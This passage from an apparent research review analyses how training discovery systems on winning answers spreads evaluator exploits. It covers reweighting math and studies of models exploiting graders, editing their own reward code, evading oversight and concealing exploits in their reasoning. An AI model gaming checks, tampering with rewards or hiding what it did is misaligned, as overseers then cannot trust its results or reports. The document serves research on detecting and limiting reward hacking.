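Outside reviewers checked several results. The organizers of the kernel competition confirmed that the winning kernel met the rules, but noted that it stores intermediate values at reduced precision, which could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. A biologist who reviewed the cell-data program warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology. Both programs show how training pushes a model towards whatever the evaluator doesn't measure, though neither is an exploit.

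### What training adds to an archive

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the system in a set of kernel runs, which provide the most useful evidence on how training and the archive interact. The table gives each version's best running time in microseconds (lower is better). All versions sampled the same number of answers.

| Training | Without archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 5,352 | 2,061 |
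| Ordinary average-reward training | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Entropic objective with adaptive β | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training without an archive barely reduced the time, as in ThetaEvolve's second control, while an archive without training cut it by more than half. Adding ordinary training to the archive cut the time by only another 4%, but training with the entropic objective cut it by 42%. With a fixed β of 2, the time was 1,484. The full system's advantage therefore depends on both training and an objective that favours the best answers.

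These results come from one run per version on one task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a lucky early kernel helped one of the other variants and that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. Ordinary training can still help, since EvoTune and ThetaEvolve got clear gains from more standard methods.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute their lead over ThetaEvolve partly to the entropic objective. With an 8-billion-parameter model and fewer samples, they reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation inequality, against ThetaEvolve's 1.50681. But ThetaEvolve's developers did not train their model on that problem, so this compares a trained system with a frozen one. On the second inequality, where both groups trained their models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues led by only 0.9472 to 0.9469.

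### Training the model that writes the harness

HarnessTTT (Ma et al., October 2026) freezes the model that writes programs and uses reward to train a second model, which writes the first one's harness. Here, the terms "program writer" and "harness writer" distinguish these two models from the proposer in a program search.

In each round, the harness writer produces a group of harnesses. The program writer makes one long attempt with each, and the best score it reaches, s, determines that harness's reward. The basic reward is (s − b) / (u − b), where b is the best score so far and u is a published reference score. This is the share of the gap between b and u that the attempt closes. The training step compares this reward with the average reward of the other harnesses in the group. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, and it adds a bonus for the top scorers. A KL anchor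 keeps the harness writer close to its original weights.

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of using the reward: to update the program writer's weights, the harness writer's context or the harness writer's weights. In the context version, both models stayed frozen and the feedback went into prompts. Each version had 320 attempts in total on Erdős's problem and the second autocorrelation inequality.

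Training the harness writer gave the highest final score on both problems and reached it soonest. After 128 attempts, its normalized scores were 1.00 on Erdős's problem and 0.90 on the inequality. The context version scored 0.34 and 0.41, respectively. Training the program writer gave 0.26 on the inequality and, on Erdős's problem, a score too low to appear on the graph.

This comparison tests only small budgets. The program writer trained on batches of 16 attempts, while TTT-Discover uses 512 answers per update and 25,600 in all. In full-scale runs on the same two problems, HarnessTTT with a 9-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Erdős's problem (0.380919 against 0.380932 for TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model), and TTT-Discover did better on the inequality (0.9472 against 0.9339).

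Each result also comes from a single search campaign, and campaigns can differ a good deal. One circle-packing campaign with the 9-billion-parameter models reached 2.541 by round 10, while another had reached only 2.515 after round 15.

On a wider set of 13 tasks, the trained harness writer beat a frozen model that revised the harness in context on 11, tied on one and lost on one. But on ten of the 13, switching from a fixed harness to the frozen model's revisions improved the score more than training did. The main exception was the Hadamard task, where in-context revision raised the score from 0.361 to 0.517 and training raised it to 0.921.

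The objective also mattered in 15-round runs on circle packing and the Hadamard task. Ma and colleagues normalized the scores so that their own method had 1.00. On circle packing, standard GRPO training scored 0.38 and a frozen harness writer scored 0.14. On the Hadamard task, GRPO scored only slightly higher than the frozen writer, at 0.26 compared with 0.21.

SIA, another system from 2026, updates both the harness and the weights of the model that does the task. Ma and colleagues argue that such designs couple the improver to what it improves and require access to the weights of the model that writes the programs. Harness files from HarnessTTT also work with closed models such as GPT-5.5.

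### Protecting the evaluator in HarnessTTT

The harness writer can create new tools in Python, so it could in principle write one that reads the answers or tampers with the scoring. Ma and colleagues therefore let generated tools reach the task only through a narrow interface. A tool can read and edit the current program, request a score and read samples of the input data. It cannot access the evaluator's code, the correct answers, the network or the general file system.

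A tool must pass checks on its code and a test run in a sandbox before it enters the search. If it fails, the model gets two chances to repair it. A separate check rejects any harness that contains the reference score. The harness writer receives a reward of −1 for invalid or repaired candidates. The public release leaves out the sandbox and most of the checking code, so other researchers cannot yet test how well the protections work.

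These measures block access to the evaluator but do not detect a program that stays within the rules and exploits a weakness in the scoring formula. Ma and colleagues label two of their 14 tasks as quarantined, one on arranging database tables for language-model queries and one on scheduling transactions. They report both scores with caveats, and say that HarnessTTT matches or beats the best earlier result on nine tasks, or seven without the quarantined two.

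The table-arranging score rose from 0.7415 with the 9-billion-parameter models to 0.9676 with the 27-billion-parameter ones, while the best earlier system scored 0.7985. The exploit that Oved and colleagues found was also in a transaction-scheduling task. A sudden jump in score or an earlier exploit in the same kind of task is a good reason to inspect the winning programs, but neither proves that they are exploits.

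### Frozen systems that match or beat training

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, published in 2026) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, "Reflective prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning". It keeps the model frozen and evolves the prompts, using the model's own reflections on earlier attempts. One possible advantage is that a written account of why a program failed contains far more information than a single score, so the system may need fewer attempts to learn. But the model has to be good enough to use the account. In EvoTune's experiments with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, adding more example programs to the prompt did not considerably improve results.

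Ma and colleagues list published GEPA results for four computer-systems tasks. GEPA did better than HarnessTTT at balancing work across the parts of a large model (0.1445 against at most 0.1294) and worse on the other three tasks, including the two quarantined ones. GEPA used GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so the comparison is weak evidence about training in general.

SimpleTES (Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison, because it uses the same gpt-oss-120b model as TTT-Discover. Ma and colleagues class it among the methods that keep the model frozen. Their table gives results for both systems on seven tasks:

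| Task | SimpleTES (frozen) | TTT-Discover (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380868 | 0.380875 |
| First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.503871 | 1.502863 |
| Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.962694 | 0.959180 |
| Fishing-net contest ↑ | 567,503 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest, millions ↑ | 849.33 | 848.41 |
| Graphics-processor kernel, microseconds ↓ | 1,183.0 | 1,290.6 |
| Removing noise from cell data ↑ | 0.740 | 0.730 |

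The frozen system is ahead on six of the seven, and the trained system is ahead on the first autocorrelation inequality. Ma and colleagues timed both kernels again on the same machine, which is why TTT-Discover's time differs from the one above. The comparison does not control for search budget, so SimpleTES may have won by searching more. Still, it shows that most of TTT-Discover's records did not require training.

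### Compute, model size and starting programs

Most of these comparisons count only the programs generated, which favours training because it leaves out the compute used for updates. TTT-Discover trains on every answer it generates. If training on a token takes about as much compute as generating three, as in the SOAR comparison, TTT-Discover uses about four times as much compute as sampling the same number of answers from the frozen model. With that compute, the frozen model could have generated about 100,000 answers instead of 25,600.

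Those extra answers would probably not have closed the gap on the kernel task, because the frozen model's scores stopped improving even with an archive. They might have narrowed it on Erdős's problem, where plain sampling had already passed AlphaEvolve.

A larger frozen model can be an alternative to training a small one, but it does not always score better. On Erdős's problem, where lower is better, plain sampling from the frozen 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.380906, while TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.380932. On both autocorrelation inequalities, the small trained model beat the large frozen one, with or without OpenEvolve. ThetaEvolve's results suggest that training helps less as a model approaches the best known score. On circle packing, training raised a small model's average by 0.25 and a larger one's by only 0.00003, compared with the longer frozen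 runs.

The starting program also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues ran HarnessTTT on the second autocorrelation inequality for 15 rounds, the score rose from 0.896 to 0.922 with their default program and from 0.909 to 0.930 with a stronger one from ThetaEvolve, so the gap narrowed but did not close. When they started from one of ThetaEvolve's finished programs, which scored 0.941, the trained harness writer reached 0.948 and a frozen harness reached 0.942. Most of the trained writer's gain came in the first round.

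A record can therefore depend heavily on earlier work by another system. ThetaEvolve's best bound on the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.50313, came from using a frozen model to make small changes to AlphaEvolve's solution. TTT-Discover started from scratch and found a different, better solution.

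## How training on winners changes the probability of an exploit

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are exploits. How much it raises the probability of an exploit depends on how often the proposer already writes one, how often it scores well without one, and how strongly the training favours high scores.

### The reweighting rule

Fix one task and one prompt, and let p_t(y) be the probability that the proposer writes answer y after t rounds of training. In each round, the system draws many answers and gives each a weight w(y). The weight might be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, or it might grow with the score. In the weighted training set, answer y has the share

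q(y) = p_t(y) w(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p_t(y) w(y).

Fine-tuning maximizes Σ q(y) log p(y). The best possible p is q itself, because any other p falls short by the KL divergence between q and p, which is never negative. Now assume perfect imitation: the system draws so many answers that chance plays no part, and training makes the proposer reproduce q exactly. Then

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) w(y) / Z, or p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · w(y).

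Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels out of any ratio. If E stands for exploits and H for honest successes,

p_{t+1}(E) / p_{t+1}(H) = [w(E) / w(H)] · [p_t(E) / p_t(H)].

Suppose a proposer writes an exploit in 0.1% of draws, an honest success in 5%, and a failure in the rest. The table shows the percentage of draws that are exploits after each round, under different kinds of selection. Failures have zero weight in every case with training.

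| Selection | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen proposer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pass/fail filter | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass/fail filter, honest success only 0.01% | 0.1 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Exploits get five times the weight | 0.1 | 9 | 33 | 71 | 93 |
| The same, with the total tilt capped at five | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a fixed prompt, each draw from the frozen proposer has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, even if earlier draws have already found one. A long run will still probably find one, since the probability of at least one exploit in 1,000 draws is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

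### Why hard tasks are dangerous

A pass/fail filter makes exploits about 20 times as common, from 0.1% of answers to 2%, because it removes the failures. Honest successes rise by the same factor, from 5% to 98%, so the ratio of exploits to honest successes stays at 1:50. Every answer then passes, so further filtering changes neither share.

It stays there only on average across runs. If the system draws 1,000 answers in the first round, there is a 37% chance that none is an exploit, and perfect imitation would then remove the exploit for good. In other runs, luck pushes its share up. If the rounds went on indefinitely, this random drift would leave about 2% of runs producing only exploits and the rest producing none.

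Exploits make up a larger share of the winners when honest success is rare. If the proposer writes exploits at a rate e and honest successes at a rate h, that share is e / (e + h). With e at 0.1%, it is 2% when h is 5%, half when h is 0.1%, and 91% when h is 0.01%. The proposer finds the exploit equally often in all three cases, but in the last it has little else to imitate. The propagation factor for frozen archives depends on the rate of honest success for the same reason.

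An archive can also raise e before any training. If the prompt already contains an exploit and the proposer copies it in 20% of draws, while honest success stays at 5%, then 80% of the samples that pass the filter are exploits. A model that imitated those samples perfectly would write exploits in 80% of draws on prompts that already contain one. It might or might not also write the exploit from an empty archive.

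### Habits that rise along with success

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the same equation without assuming perfect imitation. They define ω(y) as p_{t+1}(y) / p_t(y), whatever the training did. If s(y) measures how much of some trait answer y has, the average level of the trait changes in one step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The equation's second term covers changes in the trait score of a given answer, which might occur if the trait were measured inside the network. That term is zero here because an exploit remains an exploit. In the pass/fail example, ω is 1 / 0.051, or 19.6, for every passing answer, so the probability of an exploit rises by 0.1% × (19.6 − 1), or about 1.9 percentage points.

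The covariance can be positive for a trait that the reward ignores. Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt saying which option another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time were almost unaffected by them. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brings no extra reward.

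In every condition, the covariance summed over the run matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average. This agreement checks the accounting more than it tests a prediction, because ω is only known after the update. But the experiment shows how a habit can spread without being rewarded itself. A proposer that often inspects the test set-up before writing an exploit could learn to inspect test set-ups in general, because the inspections occur together with high scores.

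If p_t(y) is zero for every answer y that has a given trait, no weight in the equation can raise the probability of that trait.

### Score weights and the KL anchor

Exploits often score higher than honest programs, so training that uses the scores gives exploits more weight. If they get five times as much weight as honest successes in every round, the ratio of exploits to honest successes goes from 1:50 to 5:50, 25:50, 125:50 and 625:50, which gives the 9%, 33%, 71% and 93% in the table. Rarity offers little protection, because an exploit that started out 1,000 times rarer would need only about four more rounds to reach the same share.

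Assuming that the model perfectly imitates the winners overstates how fast training changes the probability of an exploit. TTT-Discover's entropic objective can give a single best answer 20 times the weight it would get under equal weighting, but the system takes only one small training step per batch.

A KL anchor limits how far the growth can go. Let π₀ be the original model, r(y) the score and λ the strength of the anchor. The anchored objective is

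Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^{r(y)/λ}.

The ratio of exploits to honest successes can therefore rise by at most a factor of e^{(r_E − r_H)/λ}, no matter how long training continues. If λ is 0.5 and the exploit scores 0.8 more than an honest success, the factor is about 5, and exploits level off at 9% of successes.

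The cap depends on how tightly the scores are bounded. If the exploit scores 2.3 more, the factor is about 100 and exploits make up two-thirds of successes. An evaluator that can return an absurdly high number makes the anchor almost useless. The anchor must also remain the original model. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the factor of 5 applies again each round, and the exploit share reaches 93% after four rounds, just as it would with no anchor.

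TTT-Discover's anchor is weak by this measure. The method uses the normalized weight w in place of the score. With λ at 0.1, a w that stayed 0.16 higher for exploits than for honest answers would be enough to sustain a fivefold increase in the odds of an exploit.

EvoTune's penalty instead uses the forward KL divergence, which averages log(π₀ / π) over the original model's answers. The optimal model is then π(y) = β π₀(y) / (μ − r(y)), where β is the penalty's strength and μ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This penalizes a model much more for abandoning its old answers than for adopting a rare new one. If failures score 0, honest successes 1 and exploits 1.8, and β is 0.5, the ordinary anchor holds exploits to about 3% of all answers, while the forward version lets them reach 70%. At ten times the strength, both keep exploits near 0.15%. Surina and colleagues chose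 a high β, mainly to keep the programs varied. DPO also ignores how much one answer outscores another, so an absurdly high score gives an exploit no extra advantage.

### Restarting from the base weights

Several systems, including EvoTune, return to the base weights before each round of training. Under perfect imitation, this reset does not change how often the new model produces exploits, because the trained model reproduces the training set whatever weights it started from. If 9% of the examples are exploits, 9% of the new model's answers will be too.

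The restart removes the exploit from the weights, but the examples still contain it and reintroduce it. An operator who fixes the evaluator therefore also has to rescore the old winners and delete any exploits among them.

### Equal selection pressure with and without training

Selection also acts on a frozen proposer's output. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n independent answers and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answer has a different distribution from a single draw, and a simple formula gives the size of the difference.

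Let u be the share of the proposer's answers that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and under this density the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence between the two is therefore

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 9.2 for the 25,600 draws that Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave their frozen baseline. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, and ties lower the true figure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the general case and gives upper bounds on the divergence. In the running example, if exploits score above honest successes and there are no other differences in score, the best of 1,000 draws has a divergence of 4.8 nats.

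We can use the formula to compare a frozen proposer with a trained one at equal selection pressure. In this example, the best of about 2,600 frozen draws is an exploit 93% of the time, and so is a single draw from the proposer after four rounds of fivefold weighting. The two procedures return exploits and honest successes in exactly the same proportions and diverge equally from the original proposer, so the returned programs alone can't show which procedure was used.

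After a search with the frozen model, the next draw is an exploit 0.1% of the time. After training, it is an exploit 93% of the time, and a user who takes the best of several draws adds further selection. Training changes the model's own distribution, whereas best-of-n changes only the distribution of the returned answer.

Equal KL divergence does not guarantee equal exploitation, because the divergence can include drift unrelated to the score, such as changes in the style of a trained model's comments. The formula also does not cover a search with an archive, where later samples depend on earlier ones. Matching the number of samples, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, is a fair way to compare scores, but it does not equalize the divergence, so the pressure can still differ.

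Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β differ between the two methods. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell with enough optimization while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence did not mean the same amount of overoptimization in both.

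### Measured onset curves

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent curves, for a reward with a flaw of known size. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) or health questions (HealthBench). Another language model judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers added a bonus, α = 0.5, whenever the answer had one chosen feature: certain words, a rigid format, a warm closing phrase or praise of itself. They separately logged the judge's score without the bonus as a measure of real quality. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these scores by hand and differed from the judge by 0.095 on average.

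The onset of reward hacking is the step where both the average bonus and the feature's share among top-scoring answers had passed their thresholds. The reported onset is the most common result across 12 pairs of thresholds. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which compares how common the feature was in answers that did the task well and in those that did not. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

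| Task and bias | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench, format | – | Never | – |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
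| VerInstruct, tone | – | Never | – |

The reweighting rule predicts that a rare feature with a steady advantage will stay almost invisible for a long time and then rise quickly. The successful runs broadly fit this prediction, and in five of the six the feature's frequency grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The rule also explains why onset comes later when the odds ratio is lower, since the task score then counteracts the bonus.

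The rule predicts the timing less well. If half of the answers without self-praise do the task well, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the self-praising answers do. If scores are close to 0 or 1, self-praise lowers the average score by about 0.15 and adds 0.5, a net gain of 0.35. By the same calculation, the favoured words on VerInstruct gain about 0.52. From the same starting frequency, self-praise should take about one and a half times as long to appear as the favoured words, but it took four times as long. Either it started much rarer, or growth from a low level is slower than the rule assumes.

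The size of the bonus also mattered less than the rule implies. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, and the onset for format on VerInstruct only from step 316 to step 262. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group, which probably cancels much of the difference in bonus size.

The format bias also grew slowly once it had appeared. Its share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every value of α, while on HealthBench the favoured words went from 20% to 40% in about 10 steps. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. An exploit that is hard to write correctly will spread more slowly, and the rule doesn't account for this because it treats an exploit as something the proposer either writes or doesn't.

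The two biases that the model never learned are the hardest cases for the rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that warm closings are too rare in instruction-following answers, and rigid formats too rare in health answers, for the model to find them in the time available. With unlimited samples, rarity should delay the onset of a bias only slightly. But real training draws a limited number of answers, and if none of them has the feature, training cannot reinforce it. Wang and colleagues expect that the model would find both biases with much longer training, but have not tested this. In a program search, a very rare exploit may therefore never be trained into the weights, though an archive can make it less rare by building it up in steps.

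Once hacking began, the judge's score without the bonus levelled off or fell while the total reward kept rising, as in the older curves. On HealthBench itself, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It still improved slightly with the bonus for words (44.4) or tone (43.2), but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. A model can therefore learn an exploit while its real performance is still better than before training, and a user who checks only for decline would miss it.

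### What the rule leaves out

Gradient training does not imitate perfectly, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update that comes closer to what it does. Leaving out noise and correction factors, the probability of answer y to task d changes in one step by

Δp(y | d) ≈ η p(y | d) Σ p(y′ | d′) K(y, y′) A(y′),

where the sum runs over answers y′ to the training tasks d′, and A is the advantage. K measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely.

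Suppose first that K is 1 for an answer with itself and 0 for any other pair. The change is then proportional to the square of p(y), because a rare answer seldom comes up to be reinforced. An answer 1,000 times rarer takes roughly 1,000 times as long to become common, whereas under the reweighting rule it would take only a few more rounds. This could explain the late onsets and the biases that never appeared. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this kind of growth as "rich-get-richer".

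Training on winners can make an exploit more or less likely. In the running example, honest successes are together 50 times as common as the exploit, so they get most of the reinforcement if they all look much alike. But if they are spread over 500 quite different programs, each has a probability of 0.01%, and a single exploit template at 0.1% is ten times as common as any of them.

The reweighting rule's more serious omission is generalization. It treats each task separately, so under the rule, training on one task doesn't change the exploit rate on another, and the exploit-finding tendency is exactly zero. Any tendency that researchers measure must come from the values of K between different tasks, which depend on how the network represents those tasks. If K between a sorting exploit and a similar exploit on an address list were 0.3, training that made the first five times as likely would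 make the second about 1.6 (5^0.3) times as likely, even with no address lists in the training data.

Generalization also weakens the rule's most reassuring prediction, that removing an exploit's examples removes the exploit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly. They studied traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The model evidently still learned the trait from the remaining answers, although the filter had found no examples of it there.

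The mix of training tasks also matters. Training reinforces a trick that works on one task only when that task comes up, but it can reinforce a general strategy of looking for whatever earns reward on every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start from a very low probability and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. If real models behave the same way, training on winners from one problem is less likely to produce general reward-seeking than training on winners from hundreds of problems, even if the share of exploits is the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

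## When a learned exploit becomes a general tendency

Training a proposer on exploits can have three effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The model may repeat the same exploit on the same task. It may develop an exploit-finding tendency, which makes it more likely to exploit evaluators on new tasks. It may also misbehave in settings unrelated to scores, which researchers call emergent misalignment, for example by deceiving a user or disabling a program that monitors it.

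Some results are harder to classify. A model trained on a thousand problems with one faulty test runner may exploit the same flaw on a new problem scored by that runner. The exploit evidently no longer depends on any one problem, but the model might still never look for a different flaw elsewhere.

### Fixed and trained models on the same tasks

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, compared fixed models with a trained one on the same five tasks. The models are old by now, but the comparison is unusually direct. In each task, the model could earn a high reward only by doing something the user would not want:

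1. Agree with the user's stated views when answering a philosophical question.
2. Give a generous rating to poor poems that the user plans to submit with a university application.
3. Report that a checklist is complete when it isn't. A note in the file says that the user will check for false reports.
4. Do the same, without the note in the file.
5. Change the code that computes the model's own reward, when the user has only asked how many training episodes have taken place.

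In the fixed version, a model that scored poorly received its reward, wrote down how it could do better and tried again in the same conversation. On task 4, GPT-4o-mini never produced the exploit in 10,240 single attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 conversations with feedback. The highest rate among the other three models was 97%.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the rise. Zero successes in 10,240 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.03%, and at that rate ten independent attempts would include a success only about 0.3% of the time. The feedback evidently led the model to exploits that it almost never tried without it, much as an archive can. On task 5, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o changed its reward code even with feedback.

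For the trained version, McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini by expert iteration on the first four tasks in order. For each task, they sampled answers from the current model, kept those above the reward threshold and fine-tuned the model on them. They used Task 5 only for testing.

The researchers collected training examples in two ways, using the same budget of output tokens for each. One method gave the model a single attempt at each prompt. The other gave it up to five attempts with feedback and kept the attempt that succeeded. The researchers always tested the trained models with single attempts and no feedback, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights.

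They ran each method three times. A run stopped if a task produced fewer than ten examples, which happened often:

| Task | Examples from single attempts, runs 1–3 | Examples from attempts with feedback, runs 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreeing with the user | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| 2. Overrating poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| 3. Checklist, with note | Too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
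| 4. Checklist, without note | Not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

After training with feedback, the model changed its reward code on task 5 in two of the three runs, but it never did so after training on single attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues describe these changes as very rare, even with 1,024 attempts per test.

The difference between the methods is less certain than it looks, because only one single-attempt run finished all four training tasks. That run produced zero cases in 1,024 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so it could easily have missed a very rare behaviour. The table gives firmer evidence that feedback supplied exploits that single attempts rarely found. Fine-tuning could then put those exploits into the weights. A search archive could supply exploits to a trained proposer in the same way.

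The severity of the worst cases is also uncertain. One of the trained models wrote in its reasoning that changing the reward would trick the oversight. But a reader who examined the samples counted as reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the source of the tasks, found most of them much more benign. The model in that study typically noticed that the reward code looked wrong, and in most samples it did not try to deceive anyone. A count of edited reward files therefore includes confused repairs as well as deliberate cheating.

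This experiment tests for a tendency to find exploits, since the last task was new and had a different flaw. It doesn't show how often such a tendency would arise in an ordinary search, because every training example was an exploit and each checklist task had only one prompt.

### Training on examples of exploits

Taylor and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach with *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of simple conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its answer will be graded. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses the same tasks as a test, the set has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, and only 100 of the tasks involve coding.

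Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on these conversations. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also exploited graders on unseen tasks, including more realistic tasks and ones with more serious exploits. Only some models became misaligned in other ways. The study therefore gives more consistent evidence of a tendency to find exploits than of general misbehaviour.

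In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on exploits that caused only minor harm, then tested them on tasks where an exploit would cause serious harm. The rate of successful exploits rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, the training tasks included no oversight, but the rate of exploits that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%.

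The second result is especially informative because the training examples contained no evasion to copy. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller model. However, all the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, so the models may have learned how to respond to that kind of scenario. In a human check, 88% of the scenarios with an available exploit worked as intended.

A high exploit rate after a search could also come from the model's earlier training. Without any fine-tuning by the researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each used an exploit on more than half of the tasks where it required both serious harm and evasion of oversight. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so on fewer than 10%, although some models may have recognized the test, according to the same post.

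Models also differ in how readily they generalize exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized test exploitation across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. In reinforcement learning, Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit the tests unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

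This difference matters for discovery systems because TTT-Discover trains gpt-oss-120b. In Hu and colleagues' copying experiments, an untrained version of that model copied exploits from its prompt in at most 1.1% of submissions. A model that rarely copies exploits from its prompt can still belong to a family that generalizes readily once fine-tuned on exploits, so an operator who tested only for copying could underestimate the risk of training.

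### Exploits found during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on prepared examples shows what a model can learn from exploits but skips the stage where the model finds them. Reinforcement learning includes that stage if the model sometimes produces an exploit on its own.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied reward hacking in small grid worlds described in text. Each world has an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In the "Boat Race" world, the model is supposed to complete laps but earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. Without any training for the task, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one tile to collect points.

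The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the observed and hidden rewards. The models were already good enough to find a strategy that earned some points, and they settled on it before discovering the intended one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a bonus for more varied actions did not solve the problem.

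This is evidence that training reinforces an exploit in the environment where it works. The prompts did not state the goal, so part of the poor performance may also reflect an unclear task. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, about half of the maximum. Discovery systems normally describe the task, so such misunderstandings should be less common there.

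In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, an exploit carried over to new problems with the same faulty evaluator. Each of the four trained models came to rely mainly on one of the three exploits in its training documents.

Such strong preferences suggest that the models had learned particular routines rather than a general method of looking for flaws. However, the Qwen models showed some evidence of broader learning, because they also began to write expected test answers into their code, which was not one of the three exploits.

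Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have missed many of these cases. The reasoning concealed the exploit or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time for both Qwen models. It did so almost every time for the Llama and Gemma models, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. A test for an exploit-finding tendency therefore has to check the programs themselves.

### When misbehaviour spreads beyond scoring

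MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) provided the main evidence that learned exploits can lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. They studied reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's production training, with models that learned about the exploits from documents or from the prompt. Hu and colleagues took both the exploits and this way of telling models about them from that work.

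*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues and related studies as showing that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues also saw final answers that looked safe but followed misaligned reasoning. Three measures helped: preventing the exploits, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that the exploit no longer conflicts with the instructions.

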